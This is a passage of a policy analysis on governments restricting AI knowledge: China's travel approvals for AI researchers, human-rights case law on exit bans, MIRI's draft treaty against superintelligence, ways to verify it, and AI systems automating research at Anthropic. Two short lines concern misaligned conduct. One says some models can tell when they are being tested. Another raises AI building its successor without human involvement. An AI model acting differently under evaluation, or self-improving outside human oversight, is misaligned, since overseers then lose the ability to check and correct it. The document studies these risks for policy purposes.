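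The policy may also deter researchers already abroad from returning. Walsh said China had done a "very good job" of attracting AI researchers back in recent years, "but it now seems these might be one way journeys." A researcher in California thinking of moving home must now consider whether she could leave again if the job went badly, and whether her husband and children could travel. Most Chinese researchers at American institutions already stay there, so even a small deterrent works against China's efforts to bring them back.

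Researchers who stay in China may learn less, because those who go abroad pick up other people's tacit knowledge as well as sharing their own. A laboratory that sends fewer people abroad hears less about what its competitors have tried. DeepSeek's success with a team trained largely in China suggests that this loss is tolerable, at least for a strong company. All these harms are still predictions, and anyone measuring them would also have to separate the effect of the travel approvals from that of American visa refusals.

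### When a state may stop someone from leaving

Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict the right to leave a country only if the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others, and is consistent with the other rights in the Covenant. The test does not fully bind China, which has never ratified the treaty, but it is the most widely accepted standard for judging travel restrictions.

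The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explained the test in its General Comment 27 of 1999. A restriction must suit its purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would work, and prevent enough harm to justify the burden. Laws must set precise criteria and may not give officials unlimited discretion. The right to leave covers a short holiday as well as permanent emigration, and a state may not make it depend on the purpose of the trip. In an example that bears directly on AI researchers, the Committee said a state fails the test if it stops someone from leaving "merely on the ground that he or she is the holder of 'State secrets.'"

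Officials had a plausible reason to ban Xiao and Ji from travelling, since they were investigating the founders' sale and wanted to question them. Governments often restrict suspects' travel for similar reasons. But nobody charged the two men, and officials reportedly planned to lift the ban once the founders had undone the sale. Using the ban to pressure them into giving up the deal would be much harder to defend than using it to keep witnesses available.

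Article 4 of the new regulation comes closer to meeting the first condition because it is a published rule about specific violations. It is harder to justify as necessary, since it has no time limit and leaves the decision to officials. "Industrial security" is also broader than national security and could include protecting a company's profits, which is not one of the Covenant's permitted aims.

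The approval list is the hardest of these measures to justify. The government has not published any criteria for it, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it consistently. Researchers on the list also need the state's permission to leave the country, whereas ordinary citizens may leave unless the state has a reason to stop them. Extending the list to families has the weakest justification, because most spouses and children know nothing about training AI models.

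### Three Russian cases about state secrets

The European Court of Human Rights has looked much more closely at travel bans on people who know secrets. The cases came from Russia, which had kept a Soviet rule that let officials deny a passport for foreign travel to anyone who had handled state secrets. The ban could last five years after the person's last access to the secrets, and a commission could extend it to ten. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to leave a country, and its test for restrictions is much like the Covenant's.

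Lev Bartik had worked for a state-backed company that developed rockets. After he left, he applied for a passport to visit his sick father in Germany, and in 1997 officials refused because of the secrets he had learned. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that the refusal violated his right to leave the country. It reached the same conclusion in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), about a retired military officer with family in Ukraine. In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the Court ruled on ten more applications and criticized Russia for keeping a rule it had promised to drop when it joined the Council of Europe in 1996.

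The Court argued mainly that someone who wants to betray a secret can send it in many ways without going abroad or meeting anyone in person. The Soviet Union had combined its travel ban with controls on contact with foreigners and on letters abroad, so the ban closed one of the few remaining channels. After Russia dropped the other controls, Bartik could telephone a foreigner or meet one in Moscow, so keeping him away from his father protected almost nothing.

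These rulings never bound China, and the Convention stopped binding Russia in September 2022, after the Council of Europe expelled it. The reasoning also fits China a little less well, because the Chinese government filters and monitors the internet much more closely than Russia did in the 1990s, so someone who sends a secret electronically may run a greater risk. Even so, an AI engineer in Hangzhou can talk to foreign colleagues, receive visitors and exchange encrypted messages, so the government gains little by stopping her from making private trips abroad.

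### Does keeping researchers at home contain what they know?

The Court's argument is very hard to rebut for a method like RMSNorm. The formula fits in a text message, so stopping its inventor at the border would not prevent her from revealing it. The same is true of most unpublished methods that an engineer could write down in a few pages.

The judgment an engineer gains from watching dozens of large training runs is tacit knowledge, which she cannot put into an email. She could teach some of it through months of video calls and shared code, but this would be slower and leave more evidence than a single message. If she moved to a competitor's office in San Francisco, her new colleagues could ask her about every failed run. Stopping her from moving would therefore protect knowledge that a ban on sending files would not.

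This helps Beijing's case for restricting long-term jobs abroad but hardly supports restricting short trips, because a researcher cannot teach a foreign laboratory much judgment during a week's holiday. The remaining reason to control short trips is that she might not come back. In 1933, the Soviet physicist George Gamow got permission to attend a conference in Brussels with his wife, and the couple never returned. Officials can be much more confident that a traveler will return if they keep her family at home. Bloomberg's sources did not give this as the reason for restricting Chinese families, but if it is the reason, the state is restricting relatives who hold no secrets to make sure that a researcher who does hold them comes back.

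The United States once kept a Chinese scientist from leaving because of what he knew. Qian Xuesen, a rocket expert at the California Institute of Technology, applied for American citizenship in 1949. In 1950 officials accused him of communist ties and took away his security clearance. When he tried to return to China, they stopped him and restricted him to the Los Angeles area for most of the next five years. By 1955 they no longer considered his secrets worth protecting, and they let him go during negotiations over Americans held in China.

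Qian later led China's missile program. His classified information was five years old and out of date, but he could still train engineers, choose among designs and organize a large project. His case shows why a state might fear losing a scientist for good. It also shows how badly suspicion can backfire, since Qian might well have spent his career in California if the US government had left him alone. One case is not enough to tell how often either happens.

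Leading AI researchers are valuable both for their general ability, which lasts a long time, and for what they know about current methods. That knowledge goes out of date much sooner, perhaps within a year, which is why Google DeepMind's paid non-compete clauses can work without lasting longer. China could protect most of it by requiring a similar period of paid leave before a researcher joins a foreign competitor, and she could still visit her family in the meantime. Under General Comment 27, a state would have to explain why a measure like that was not enough before it chose a harsher one.

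After a paid year at home, a researcher could still take her general ability elsewhere. To prevent that, China would have to keep her in the country for much of her working life. It could argue that AI is now so important to national security that losing her would itself be a danger. The same argument would apply to any sufficiently talented scientist, doctor or engineer, even one who had never learned a secret. The people most likely to receive offers from abroad would then have little right to leave.

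## A draft treaty that would ban frontier AI research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley want governments to stop people anywhere from producing some kinds of knowledge about AI, whereas China's travel approvals and America's export controls aim to keep such knowledge inside one country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out their draft treaty, with a commentary on each of its fifteen articles.

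The treaty would forbid anyone to build "artificial superintelligence," which it defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think developers are on course to build such a system before they know how to control it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join. The coalition might lift the restrictions after years of successful research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that many of the draft's numbers are guesses.

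*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites several other proposals for international limits on the most advanced AI, including the AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" and a global convention suggested by the philosopher William MacAskill. This section looks closely at MIRI's draft because it spells out limits on research clause by clause.

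### Training limits at 10²² and 10²⁴ operations

Article IV sorts training runs by the total number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors see the code and data first, developers use only methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must agree in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |

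Companies had passed the upper limit by 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using those models, so the draft allows this but bans further training of more than 10²³ operations on any existing model.

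Any group of chips faster than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit undetected but would struggle to reach the upper one.

These limits would do little to stop algorithmic research directly, because the published experiments behind every innovation in Barnett's 2025 catalog fit under the upper limit.

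### Why the draft limits research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and give three reasons for doing it anyway.

Ordinary algorithmic progress would make the chip limits less effective over time. At the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a single H100 could do after two and a half years what takes 16 today. To enforce the limits, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

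Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer alone with a 7.2-fold reduction in the computing needed, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials can prepare for a steady decline by lowering the limits on a schedule, but a jump could make a permitted cluster dangerous before they noticed.

Finally, a completely different approach to AI might need far less computing than today's neural networks, and limits on chips would then offer almost no protection.

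The steady decline is the best documented of these dangers, though estimates of its speed vary widely. Nobody can say how likely researchers are to find a new approach that needs little computing power. Yet guarding against one requires the widest ban, because officials would have to watch fields that have never produced a dangerous system.

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds.

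| Restricted research | Why the draft includes it |
|---|---|
| Better training methods for general-purpose AI | Developers could build more capable models within the compute limits |
| Training spread across many separate groups of chips | Developers could avoid monitored facilities |
| New ways to manufacture AI chips | Factories could produce chips that nobody tracks |
| Faster or more efficient chip designs | A data center would need less electricity and be easier to hide |

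The draft allows and encourages work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks. This work is exempt only if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI but expect that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI."

The treaty's technical body would divide restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could carry out controlled research if their government monitored it and let the body review it. The draft does not assign any of the four kinds to either class, so a chip designer reading it today could not tell whether her government would monitor her work or prosecute her for it.

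The draft treaty also bars member states from assisting prohibited research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or by bringing collaborators together. Scher and colleagues made the list this long to stop people from dividing a project among countries. If a company in one country hired a programmer in a second to run chips in a third, all three governments would have to step in.

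A professor could probably still teach the Transformer, because the clause concerns research that the treaty prohibits and the Transformer is old. But she could not teach a prohibited method discovered last month, even at a blackboard. The commentary suggests that governments start with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

The draft treaty is unclear about how large an improvement must be to be restricted. Article VIII refers to methods that would "significantly" raise a model's capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing it needs. RMSNorm, which cut the training time of a translation model by 6.9%, seems too small an improvement to count. But the commentary calls for a ban on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train," which would cover RMSNorm. This broader wording fits the danger better, because about sixteen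 savings of that size would together make training three times as fast. However, it would also outlaw much everyday engineering.

### Who may redraw the lines

The technical body's Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would interpret these categories and could propose changes to them. Researchers could ask it for a ruling or a new definition. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately move the boundary of restricted research for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council. The United States and China would at first hold the council's only two seats, each with a veto.

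Either power could therefore block a new restriction it disliked or keep an old one in place. Other countries would help interpret the rules but would have no vote on the final result. An official whom only the United States and China can remove could ban a Brazilian researcher's subject overnight. The draft sets no deadline for answering her questions and gives her no appeal, since only states can use its dispute procedure. American judges objected to the licensing of encryption code partly because it lacked such protections.

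### A faster way to train a medical model

Suppose a hospital team in Lyon is training a model to find tumors in scans, and one member invents a training method that reaches the same accuracy with a fifth of the computing. The draft gives medical diagnosis as an example of permitted research, so the project seems to be allowed at first.

The answer depends on why the method works. If it exploits something peculiar to scans, such as the usual position of the organs, it will not help anyone build a general-purpose model, and the exemption should apply. If it changes how any neural network learns, it might also cut the cost of training language models to a fifth, which would probably count as a dramatic reduction. The team may not know which is true, and to find out it would have to try the method on a language model, which might itself be prohibited research.

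The hospital needs no approval for a training run below 10²² operations. Above that, it may use only methods on the approved list, which would not yet include a new one. Article IV lets the technical body exempt medical projects from the size limits, but does not make clear whether an exemption also covers unapproved methods. Adding the method to the list would help the hospital, but it would also reveal the method to every other developer unless officials kept the entry secret.

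A cautious official would probably classify the work as controlled and let the hospital use the method under supervision but not publish it. Patients elsewhere would then have to wait longer for the benefits than patients in Lyon.

If officials prohibited the method altogether, the team would have to report it to Research Controls through a secure system for accidental discoveries. Under Article X, the technical body must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Each government might take comfort from knowing what the other knows, but giving the method to the two governments best able to exploit it is at odds with containing a dangerous idea.

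### Interviews, auditors and inspections

Article IX makes each government responsible for enforcing the ban at home. A national agency would get to know the researchers who work close to the forbidden topics, explain the rules to them and punish violations.

Rival states would not simply trust one another's agencies, so the article suggests several international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work on related subjects, and could track where these people work. The two countries could also place auditors inside selected organizations, such as former AI laboratories.

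A researcher's own government could supervise her interview to prevent misconduct. This might protect her from a bullying foreign official, but she would be very unlikely to reveal a secret government project with someone from her government in the room.

The draft leaves the exact penalties to national law and requires them to be proportionate and strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues mention the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also want to reward compliance, since the treaty would put many AI researchers out of a job. They cite the Moscow center for former Soviet weapons scientists as a model.

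Article X relies heavily on people who report violations. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent them from doing so, forbids governments to retaliate against them or their families, and offers them asylum and documents for safe travel. States are also expected to use satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and the article forbids them to obstruct one another's efforts.

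Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But every inspection would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto inspections of its own laboratories, which are the ones that matter most. The two powers would have to rely on their own intelligence services to check on each other.

Article XII allows sanctions and visa bans against a country that violates the treaty, including its research rules, in pursuit of superintelligence. It also allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

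### How many people would governments have to watch?

Scher and colleagues argue that governments could track researchers because few people can advance the most capable AI. Their estimates of how many depend on how broadly the group is defined.

| Group | Estimated size | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | The head of an Amazon laboratory would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget |
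| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models contain 2,708 names, and some companies publish no lists |
| People who attend leading AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate of attendance |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | Company staff figures |
| People with at least basic AI skills | Millions to tens of millions | Users of online AI courses and tools |

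Officials could know a few hundred people individually, and other specialists would notice if many of them suddenly stopped publishing or changed jobs. Drawing up a list of these people would be harder, because the estimate of a few hundred is based on common belief and one executive's remark.

Interviewing 5,000 people regularly is still practical. Two interviews a year for each person would come to about 40 every working day, which a modest international staff could manage. But useful ideas also come from universities, and a list of company staff would have missed the two academics who developed RMSNorm.

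Adding everyone who attends the leading conferences would cover most such academics and raise the number of interviews to about 560 a day. Governments would then question many students and specialists in harmless subjects. A sensible agency would interview a sample and reserve closer monitoring for people with relevant experience.

In his 2026 paper on verification, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter. No state could interview the tens of millions of people with basic skills. It could only outlaw the research and rely on most people to obey, as it does with other crimes. Chip workers are also too numerous to follow one by one, so Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring their companies instead.

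### From whistleblowers to lie detectors

Scher examines enforcement more closely than the draft treaty does. He uses "restricted research" only for research that a treaty bans, whereas the draft also applies the term to controlled research. Of the 28 mechanisms in his catalog, 20 concern either secret projects or organizations that have declared themselves to inspectors. The other eight concern the monitoring of known chips and the spread of AI systems and methods.

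Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. He points to the American financial regulator as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals, though Scher admits that AI research would be harder for them to detect than a weapons program. He also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for an illegal project to see who accepts.

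Many of his other mechanisms have weaknesses that he acknowledges.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| International search warrants | A judge accepted by the host country approves searches of homes, files and computers | Local officials may tip off suspects, and foreign ones may overreach |
| Lie detection | Officials use polygraphs during interviews | Scientists have not shown that polygraphs screen people reliably |
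| Signed statements | Several employees from different divisions swear that no banned research is under way | A capable cheat could easily defeat it |
| Registration of research plans | Inspectors review projects before they start | Nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to |
| Automated code review | An AI system searches a company's code for banned methods | Inspectors must prove that it checks everything and that nobody can fool it |
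| Records on request | Organizations keep notes and code for inspection | It gives weaker evidence than auditors on site |
| Tests of finished models | Unexplained gains in ability suggest secret research | Inspectors need access to the model, and some models can tell when someone is testing them |

The catalog also includes resident auditors, like those the United States has placed in every nuclear power plant since 1978. Stricter measures include monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secure offices where they could not bring their own phones. Scher prefers automated checks for declared organizations because a program can report suspicious code and keep the rest private. Some of these tools still need a lot of development.

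The threat of punishment might do more than any of them. Scher informally guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce the total effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

Even if he is right, progress might slow by much less. If methods now improve threefold each year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. With a tenth of the effort, it would take 21 years if progress slowed in proportion. But people who continued illegally would probably concentrate on the most promising ideas. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that progress depends on the square root of research computing. If the same were true of effort, a tenth of the effort would produce a tenfold gain in less than seven years, which is too soon for a treaty that may need to last for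 decades.

### Vague boundaries and substitute methods

The Lyon example shows how hard it would be to apply the draft's categories. Scher and colleagues rely on Research Controls to settle doubtful cases, and Scher thinks that registering plans in advance would prevent most accidental violations. An honest researcher would be better off with someone to ask, but she would need to ask often, and a cautious official has little reason to say yes. Hardly anyone would notice if he approved a harmless project, while approving a dangerous one could in his view endanger the world. The ban would probably end up blocking research well beyond its written limits.

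Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a treaty restricted only machine learning, in which a system learns from data, researchers might pursue the same abilities by other methods. Their draft therefore extends to other approaches whenever these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. The commentary mentions brain-inspired designs, genetic algorithms (which improve programs through repeated mutation and selection), and the older style of AI in which programmers write explicit rules.

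This closes the legal gap but makes the boundary even vaguer, since officials would have to judge how promising a method is before anyone has made it work. It also does little to help detect banned research. Scher and colleagues admit that work on an alternative approach might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

### Could anyone verify the ban?

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that states can verify any limits on AI development. He compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and measure uranium, but a company training a language model on rented chips looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. The necessary knowledge is public, and in his view "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice."

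He overstates the difficulty for large training runs. MIRI's draft would keep the rented chips in a monitored building and have inspectors see the code before any run above 10²² operations. The most capable models also need thousands of chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors would not have to judge from outside the building, though they would still need better tools to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

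His argument is much stronger against the research ban, because even Scher considers the clusters behind many past innovations too small to detect. The treaty's two halves also depend on each other. The chip limits work only if algorithmic research stays slow, and governments can most easily detect that research when it uses many chips. A few years of successful secret research would weaken both halves. Rendall and colleagues likewise question whether states would accept the monitoring that a moratorium requires. They expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware anyway.

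Koonin also expects states to cheat. Governments have repeatedly failed to keep their promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and AI offers military advantages that clean air does not. He thinks open democracies would comply visibly while authoritarian states treated compliance as optional, so a treaty would hold back the wrong countries.

Scher and colleagues assume that leaders will sign only once they believe superintelligence could kill everyone. A leader who believes this has no reason to want to win the race. But leaders would have to keep believing it for decades and also agree about which research is dangerous. A general who considered one small prohibited project both safe and militarily useful would still be tempted to fund it.

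### Abuse of power and lost benefits

A government with a list of AI researchers, a record of their jobs and the power to ban their work could easily misuse all three. Scher warns that officials might use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He thinks whistleblower protection carries little of this risk, but that other measures would need extremely careful design.

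Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom than a treaty would be. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They propose narrow legal powers, international control and openness as safeguards against abuse of the treaty. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and a treaty would prevent it. It is less reassuring to a scientist whose government uses the treaty as an excuse to question her. The safeguards are also much less developed in the draft than the powers they are supposed to limit.

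Far more people would lose the benefits of better AI. Koonin's examples are better diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and economic growth. He doubts any government could resist pressure for long from doctors, farmers and software developers who wanted better AI.

The draft would preserve many of these benefits, because people could keep using existing models and researchers could keep building specialized ones. A hospital could keep its tumor detector, for example, but would lose whatever future general-purpose models might have done for medicine, which nobody can estimate well. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with costs to industry and financial markets, because they think the alternative may be extinction. Whether readers find this trade reasonable will depend on whether they put the risk of extinction at something like one in ten or consider it negligible.

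### Researchers who move abroad

The draft contains no general travel ban, so an ordinary AI researcher could emigrate. It mentions people's movements only in special cases, such as visa bans against a country that breaks the rules, safe passage for whistleblowers, and searches of people leaving a site under inspection.

This freedom could undermine the rest of the system. Barnett points out that tracking and interviewing researchers would work less well if they moved to states that are hard to monitor or refuse to cooperate. The draft limits the danger by keeping AI chips from countries outside the treaty, so researchers who moved there would have trouble testing their ideas in large models. They could still do research that needs only a few chips, and some of these countries may have bought larger supplies before the treaty began.

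A government that took this risk seriously might want to stop its best researchers from leaving, as China reportedly does. It could argue that it was protecting everyone from extinction, not just guarding its own industry. But a researcher who stays at home can still send a formula abroad, which is the problem the European Court of Human Rights saw in Russia's travel bans.

Governments could try milder measures first. They could pay researchers well to do permitted work, as the center in Moscow did. They could also require a small number of leading experts to report moves abroad, without needing permission. Barnett thinks a state would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret program unnoticed, because there are so few of them. If so, these reports would give other governments much of the warning they need.

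## Limiting AI research done by AI systems

Secrecy laws, export licenses, exit bans and treaty interviews all target people. They can work only if the number of people who can improve the best AI systems is limited and a government can find them. AI companies are now using AI systems for part of this work. If models end up doing most of it, a government that wants to slow algorithmic progress will have to control what running models do, and where researchers live and whom they work for will matter much less.

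### When the know-how is in the model

A secret AI project today needs both experts and chips. Scher points out that once models can do the research, such a project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. An intelligence agency could then no longer rely on detecting the project by noticing that well-known researchers had stopped publishing or changed jobs. Barnett expects rules aimed at human researchers to become "far less effective" at that point.

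Tacit knowledge would also become easier to copy. If a model picks up an experienced engineer's judgment in training, anyone who copies its weights gets that judgment too. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and fit on an ordinary external drive.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. According to Barnett, training may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few can run the finished model. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored have about 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold one of those open models. A small research project run by AI could therefore operate legally without inspectors seeing it.

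The draft lets people keep using existing models. Barnett, who builds on the draft, explains that today's models are not "catastrophically dangerous," a label he also applies to any model that can substantially help develop one that is. Whether the exemption makes sense therefore depends on how much AI research these models can already do.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale the index uses, which comes from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads," completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involved.

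Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including messages between employees, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The obvious weakness is that Anthropic's models graded the work of Anthropic's models. The figure also measures the share of work, not the speed of research. A company could give a quarter of its research to AI and advance no faster if that quarter was never the bottleneck.

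OpenAI made a similar claim that month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern," a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

People are still essential at both companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so human attention had become the bottleneck. Hiring managers were putting more weight on judgment and less on technical expertise. Controls on hiring and travel would therefore still affect people the companies need, at least for now.

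### Did the pace of research double?

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes a warning threshold that Anthropic has set for itself. The company reaches it when its models' abilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to progress, and AI is plausibly the reason. By then, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development.

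In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same report, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that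 AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave only 1.4. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gains, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

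Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. Those using its best unreleased model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI raises their productivity.

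Both numbers could still be right. If AI made just over half of the work 12 times faster and did not speed up the rest, the whole job would go about twice as fast. Anthropic was already seeing this effect by June, when The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is disputed. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it has. Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

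Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drives the speedup would hurt the company commercially and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, withholding these methods slows the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also prevents the public from checking whether the company is approaching a danger it has itself described.

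### Proposals to slow automated research

Employees of AI companies called for restraint in a nonbinding letter, "Pacing the Frontier." The most detailed proposals come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry jointly regulate the pace, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

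Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as the automation index. METR's earlier, separate assessment shows why the terms of access matter. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data and could remove anything that was not already public, so an evaluator working under such terms can learn a great deal but tell the public little of it.

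On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It distinguishes using AI to help with research from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on computing power, but has not proposed any figures.

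| Measure | What it limits | Who checks | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Using a new leading model to improve later models' abilities, for 14 days after training | Anthropic, with outside evaluators planned | Nobody; the company calls it an experiment |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | The start of pre-training, by at least six weeks | Anthropic, with outside evaluators planned | Nobody; also an experiment |
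| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Outside organizations | Nobody yet; Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit them |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | The same use of a new model, for 60 to 90 days or longer | A government agency could extend the wait | Leading companies, if Congress passes it |
| Amodei's proposed ability thresholds | Training or deploying models that pass a threshold without matching gains in safety | A government agency would set the thresholds | Leading companies, if Congress passes them |

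The waiting periods are much milder than most controls on knowledge because they restrict nobody's right to publish, travel or change jobs. But they may achieve very little. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who advocates stopping altogether, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once full self-improvement begins. Six 14-day waits add up to twelve weeks, and six 90-day waits to about a year and a half.

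Even that overstates the delay, because research continues with the previous model during the wait. Anthropic's employees had reported about half as large a boost from that model, Claude Mythos 5, as from the newest one. A company might also describe borderline work as safety research, since some projects improve both a model's safety and its abilities.

Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone. But the US government has mostly resisted binding ones. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump responded to the September essay by calling fears about AI "a hoax" and rejecting new rules. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. The Senate's bill on unsafe models would be binding, but it would also override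 state AI laws. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei and have proposed permanently outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first.

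### Controls on what models can do

A rule about how companies use their models requires a way to check that the companies comply. Scher's catalog of verification methods includes several that apply to models.

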